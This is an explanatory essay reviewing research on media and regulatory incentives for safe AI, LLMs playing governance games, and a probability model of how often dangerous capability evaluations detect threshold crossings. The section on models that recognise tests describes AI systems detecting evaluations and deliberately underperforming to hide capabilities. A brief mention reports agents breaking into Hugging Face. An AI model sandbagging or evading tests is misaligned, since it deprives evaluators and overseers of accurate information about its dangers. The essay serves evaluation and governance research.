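Few users can check an AI system or its regulator themselves, and most rely on what they read. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) therefore added a fourth population, the commentariat, made up of journalists and other commentators who advise users whether to adopt AI and may pay to investigate first. Di Stefano is again a co-author. Balabanova and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*.

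A commentator gains reputation from correct advice and loses it from wrong advice. Investigating guarantees correct advice, while a commentator who does not investigate is wrong with probability p. Investigating pays if

(share of users who follow advice) × p × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose everyone follows the advice, uninformed advice is wrong half the time, and the gain and the loss are both 1. The left side is then 0.5 × 2 = 1. Commentators investigate if it costs 0.5 and do not if it costs 5. In the costly case, the gain and loss would have to add up to more than 10. (One passage in the preprint defines p as the chance of being right, but the payoff tables use it as the chance of being wrong. At the value of 0.5 in the main simulations, the two are the same.)

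Balabanova and colleagues compare two targets for these investigations. When commentators investigate developers, users adopt only safe products. A safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one sells nothing. Losing all sales is a far heavier penalty than a fine of 1.5, so developers comply without enforcement. The media then replace formal regulation, as regulators, who receive 4 either way, stop enforcing.

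If commentators stop investigating and merely guess, nothing else in this arrangement gives developers a reason to build safely. Safe and unsafe products sell equally well, so developers lose 0.5 by building safely and gain nothing. Regulators could restore the incentive with a fine of 1.5 on each unsafe product that users adopt. Users would still adopt half of the unsafe products, so the fine would average 0.75 per unsafe product, more than the 0.5 lost by building safely. But even if every developer were unsafe, regulators would gain from enforcing only if their reward per catch exceeded 1.5. In the simulations, when commentators had little reputation at stake, factual reporting collapsed and more AI was unsafe.

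When commentators investigate regulators instead of developers, they provide the information users need to trust conditionally. Users then adopt only where the regulator enforces, so regulators enforce as long as doing so costs less than 4. The media can therefore strengthen formal regulation by investigating regulators, but only below that cost, whereas investigating developers works at any cost of enforcement.

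These results suggest that investigating developers is the better choice wherever regulators are weak, but the model assumes that both kinds of investigation cost commentators the same. Finding out whether an advanced AI system is safe takes specialists and access to the system, whereas finding out whether a regulator carried out its inspections may take little more than documents and interviews. If investigating developers costs 5 and investigating regulators costs 0.5, commentators in the example above will investigate only regulators.

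The fixed chance of error may also make the media look more reliable than they are. Once nearly all developers are safe, a commentator who recommends every product without investigating is nearly always right. If p fell to 0.1, the left side of the condition would be 0.2, too little to justify even the low-cost investigation. Journalists could become complacent in the same way as auditors. The model also assumes that readers eventually learn who was right, which is doubtful for rare or delayed harms. Balabanova and colleagues recognise that commentators may try to shape the agenda, but the payoffs reward only accuracy.

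Di Stefano also co-wrote a third paper from the workshop, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* In it, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether media coverage could bring about safe development and adoption without government regulation. They point to a case in which reporting changed an AI company's conduct. The news site Vox revealed contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses. The case concerned employment contracts, though, and a reporter can read a contract much more easily than test a model.

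### Language models as players

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game. Unlike in the simulations, players did not copy one another and strategies did not spread. GPT-4o from OpenAI and Mistral Large from the French company Mistral each took all four roles in separate runs. The prompt described the roles, listed the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and asked for a choice between "Option A" and "Option B". The labels were neutral so that words such as "trust" would not influence the answer. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not communicate.

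Some results matched the theory. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, and when there was no gain, they investigated more if they lost more from wrong advice. When commentators could investigate developers, most developers were safe and regulators never enforced. The results matched the theory less well when commentators could investigate regulators. Regulators still mostly did nothing, although the theory predicts that investigation pushes them to enforce, and developers were less safe than predicted.

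Some of these choices test very little, judging by the one prompt that the preprint prints in full. Enforcement costs 5 in that prompt, and the regulator earns at least 2.8 more by doing nothing in all eight possible situations, so it can find the right answer just by comparing pairs of numbers. The commentator's choice is just as easy whenever the user adopts or refuses, because investigating then costs 5 and brings no benefit. Once these two players make the obvious choices, the developer does best to be unsafe (2 instead of 1.5) and the user does best to refuse (0 instead of −0.2). Working this out takes several steps of reasoning about other players, but the prompt told the models to output only their choice.

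The companion study *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) returned to the three-player game without the media. Di Stefano and Han are its joint last authors. The same two language models played the game with and without conditional trust, for one round and for ten.

In one-round games with conditional trust, GPT-4o's players tended to adopt, comply and enforce whether enforcement cost 0.5 or 5, although they were less cooperative at the higher cost. Mistral Large's players mostly refused, cut corners and did nothing at either cost. The theory predicts success at the low cost and mostly failure at the high one, so each model matched it about half the time. Without conditional trust, Mistral Large's players were more trusting and cooperative than GPT-4o's at the high cost.

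The results changed again when the game lasted ten rounds. When GPT-4o played the developers and regulators, they started out cooperative and became less so, while the users it played trusted little throughout. With Mistral Large, cooperation and trust dipped and then recovered. In most earlier game theory, by contrast, repeated play between the same players makes cooperation more common, because each can respond to what the others did.

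Buscemi and colleagues then gave one player at a time a personality, such as a "strict" or "lenient" regulator, in a one-round game with conditional trust, harmful unsafe AI and cheap enforcement. The theory predicts success in this setting. But with most personalities, in both models, users refused, developers cut corners and regulators did nothing. GPT-4o had been trusting in the same game without personalities, so adding one line to the prompt could reverse its result.

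Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models may have absorbed public distrust of institutions from their training data. They compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of people for an experiment, and warn that the choice strongly affects the results. They also note that language models can struggle with the mathematics and that their inner workings are opaque.

Comparing a hundred runs of GPT-4o to a sample of a hundred people is too generous, because the runs all come from one system, while people differ in experience, interests and attitudes to risk. The language models also had nothing at stake, and neither study had people play the same game. When a model's answers depart from the theory, we therefore can't tell whether they reflect human behaviour that the theory misses, an error in reading the table, or the effect of the wording. Agreement with the theory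 is not much better evidence, because a model can reach the predicted answer by simple arithmetic without resembling a regulator.

The experiments are more informative about how AI systems would behave if companies or governments used them to help make regulatory decisions, which the study also set out to examine. The results depended on the prompt and the model, which supports the study's warning against automating governance. But GPT-4o and Mistral Large are now old models, and their particular choices are a poor guide to what current systems would do.

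## How likely tests are to detect dangerous capabilities

Auditors, regulators and journalists can encourage safe development only if someone can tell which AI systems are dangerous. The 60% rate at which a good auditor finds unsafe behaviour in the auditing game was an assumption. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, a preprint released in December 2024, Bova, Di Stefano and Han used a probability model and simulations, instead of a game, to examine what such a rate might depend on. The three divided the work as they had in the auditing study.

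The preprint concerns dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful, such as deceive its operators or help someone build a biological weapon. Companies use these tests to judge whether a system has crossed a danger threshold. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

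### Assumptions and formula

The model puts all danger on one scale and orders the tests by the level of danger they can reveal. A test never detects danger above a system's true level, so there are no false alarms, but tests at or below that level may miss what the system can do. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

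Test sensitivity, r(y), measures how densely and reliably the tests cover danger level y. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can be greater than 1. The probability that the estimate comes out at ŷ or lower is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from ŷ to the true level. The estimate can be that low only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. To see where the exponential comes from, divide this part of the scale into thin slices. The chance of detection in each slice is the sensitivity times the slice's width, and multiplying the chances of a miss across all the slices gives the formula. If the integral is 1, the tests miss everything in that range 37% of the time. If it is 2, they do so 14% of the time.

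This multiplication assumes that tests fail independently, so that a miss at one level does not make a miss at the next level more likely.

### A worked example

In the preprint's illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and the danger level of AI systems rises by 1 each period. Bova and colleagues compare a stronger and a weaker set of tests, and their stated results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. When a system reaches level 6, there is an 86% chance that the stronger tests have detected the crossing and a 39% chance that the weaker ones have. By level 10, the integral for the weaker tests is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the probability that they have still missed the crossing is exp(−2.5), or about 8%.

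Suppose evaluators cannot afford good tests for severe dangers, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The integral is then 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 for the stronger tests, which miss the crossing 9% of the time. For the weaker tests it is only 0.9, and they miss the crossing 41% of the time. Bova and colleagues also reverse the pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.1 up to level 6 and full sensitivity above it:

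| Coverage | Stronger tests miss | Stronger tests' average delay | Weaker tests miss | Weaker tests' average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.005% | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Poor above level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 | 41% | 1.3 |
| Poor below level 6 | 0.03% | 1.4 | 12% | 2.2 |

The average delays, measured in periods, include only crossings that the tests eventually detect. When the weaker tests' coverage gets worse, many late detections become misses, so their average delay falls from 1.5 to 1.3. A short average delay therefore doesn't show that the tests are good.

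The threshold's position also matters. If it were at level 8 instead of 5, both sets of tests would have an 82% chance of missing the crossing, because coverage is poor above level 6.

The tests also underestimate danger before and after the threshold. At a constant sensitivity k, the average underestimate soon approaches 1/k, which is 0.5 for the stronger tests and 2 for the weaker, because the highest successful test lies on average 1/k below the true level. (The preprint calls this bias positive, but defines it as the average estimate minus the true level, which makes it negative.) A government that knew its tests underestimated danger by 2 could compensate by acting when the estimate reached 3.

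That correction fails when coverage is uneven. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the stronger tests underestimate a system at level 10 by 3.6 on average, although their error was only 0.5 up to level 6. If the pattern is reversed, a system that has just reached the threshold of 5 appears to be at about 1.1. The stronger tests will almost certainly detect the crossing later, but they won't give advance warning of it.

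### Competition and the budget for tests

Bova and colleagues then simulated a set of tests that evaluators build up over time. In one simulation, competition between AI companies makes spending on new tests fall quickly as systems become more capable and profitable. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the underestimate shrinks. Then the systems' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure, the underestimate jumps just past the danger threshold, and the tests become very unlikely to detect that the threshold has been crossed. Because the early estimates were accurate, people could believe they understand the danger just before they lose track of it.

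Bova and colleagues take the fall in spending from race models as an input to their simulation, in which companies make no choices of their own. The simulation therefore shows what underinvestment would do, but is no evidence that competition causes it. Bova and colleagues do cite some evidence of hurried testing. The evaluation organisation METR, for instance, had far fewer resources to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release than its own example protocol called for.

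Evaluators with a limited budget must also choose which levels of danger to test for. Suppose they can afford a sensitivity of 0.5 across the whole scale and can move resources freely between levels. If they put everything into testing above level 5, sensitivity there would double and the chance of missing the crossing would fall from 8% to under 1%, but their estimate would stay at 0 until the crossing. If they put everything into testing below level 5, the average underestimate at the threshold would fall from 1.8 to 1.0, but no test could detect the crossing.

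The simulations of test-building lead to similar conclusions. Evaluators who test only near the current frontier of AI capabilities choose what to test for using past estimates, which are too low, so their errors accumulate. Evaluators who test only for a distant threshold cannot detect danger as it increases towards that threshold. They may then cut spending because they find so little, and overlook harms that begin below the threshold. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting each period's budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers, though they do not calculate the best split.

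The preprint also advises starting early. Evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time, and they know less about how fast danger is rising. If systems are close to the threshold and earlier ones proved more dangerous than they first appeared, the preprint suggests that governments consider requiring companies to scale up in smaller steps, which would leave more time for testing.

### Models that recognise tests

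An AI system may perform badly on a test because it recognises the test and hides what it can do. The preprint gives this as one reason that sensitivity may fall at high levels of danger. It cites work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which observed language models deliberately underperforming on dangerous capability evaluations in 2024.

The problem has probably grown since then. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Decoder. Such a model may give the answers that evaluators expect. However, OpenAI's statement does not establish how often recognising a test leads a model to hide a dangerous capability.

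Deliberate underperformance undermines the model more than lower sensitivity would, because it makes tests fail together. Suppose one dangerous system in ten recognises the tests and underperforms on all of them. The stronger tests in the example would then miss the crossing about 10% of the time instead of 0.005%. Doubling the number of tests would not help, because the same systems would underperform on the new ones.

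Evaluators would do better to make tests harder to recognise, for example with realistic data and tool responses, or to use evidence from outside the tests. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. Evaluators could also directly measure a model's ability to underperform. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes an evaluation of whether a model can pretend to lack dangerous capabilities. However, a model that is good at this might also hide that ability.

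### Sudden jumps in capability

Danger rises steadily in the worked example, but recent results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, look more like jumps. AISI measures models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

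AISI spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run (11 and 12 runs, respectively). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

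The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is reasonable when testing what a model can do. Because the safeguards were off, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) cautions that the results do not reflect public use.

With the weaker tests, a system that jumps from level 4 to level 9 has an 86% chance of triggering at least one test above the threshold, compared with 39% for a system that moves from 5 to 6. In the formula, then, a jump does not make detection less likely, but it removes the warning beforehand. The possibility of jumps also strengthens the case for building tests for severe dangers early, because tests just above the current frontier may be obsolete by the time they are ready.

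An estimate based on the hardest test passed can also miss differences between systems that reach the top of the available tests. In Zero Energy, both Astra models solved every completed run, so such an estimate would rate them equally. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Part of the jump may come from the kind of test. An attack succeeds only if every step in a long chain succeeds, so small improvements at each step compound. In a 32-step attack with no retries, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from 3% to 72%. The security company Irregular uses challenges of graded difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large but less all-or-nothing improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of easy, 15% of medium and 17% of hard challenges, while GPT-6 Astra solved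 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

### One scale and no false alarms

Irregular's figures also raise doubts about ordering tests by severity, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, though difficulty is not the same as danger and the formula allows sensitivity to vary between levels. But a score of 30%, on its own, could mean either that a system lacks most of the relevant abilities or that the tests often miss them.

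A single scale is harder to defend when dangers combine. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats dangerous capabilities and misalignment (a model's failure to behave as its developers and users intended) as separate risks that can multiply each other. Its example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bova and colleagues accept that the greatest risks come from combinations, such as long-term planning with deception, and leave extending their model to several scales for later work. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* adds that turning test results into risk ratings requires threat modelling, which examines the situations in which a capability would cause concern.

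In this model, the estimate is the highest result of any test, so a single false alarm at level 9 would raise it to 9 even if every other test gave a lower result. In practice, evaluators might dismiss such a result, but according to the preprint, companies facing a deadline have a motive to treat real warnings as false alarms.

Companies can also act before a test detects that a system has crossed a threshold. While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it said that it could not rule out the Critical level and that it had scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. This approach avoids the delay in the preprint's model but leads to some unnecessary precautions. It also depends on an upper bound for what a system might be able to do. The preprint models only the lower bound and lists the upper bound as an open question.

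### Fitting the model to real tests

The sensitivities in the preprint are illustrative, and nobody appears to have fitted the model to real evaluation data. Bova and colleagues considered a case study but decided against one after looking at reports by Apollo Research and METR. Apollo reported the percentage of responses that showed scheming (an AI's deceptive pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) in six groups of tasks. METR reported pass rates for 50 groups of tasks and partial-credit scores on a set of harder research problems. Neither set of results can be converted directly into a sensitivity at each level of danger. To do that, evaluators would have to combine several sets of tests into one measure, allow for false alarms, and run extra experiments to measure each test's accuracy.

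Repeated attempts at the same task could be a starting point for estimating how often tests miss a capability. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a single attempt would miss the ability 70% of the time, and ten independent attempts would all miss it about 3% of the time. The models' scores also rose with the amount of computation they could use, so a test's sensitivity depends partly on how much computation evaluators allow. But these data cover only an ability that AISI found. To learn how often tests miss an ability altogether, evaluators would need to try them on systems whose dangerous capabilities they already knew.
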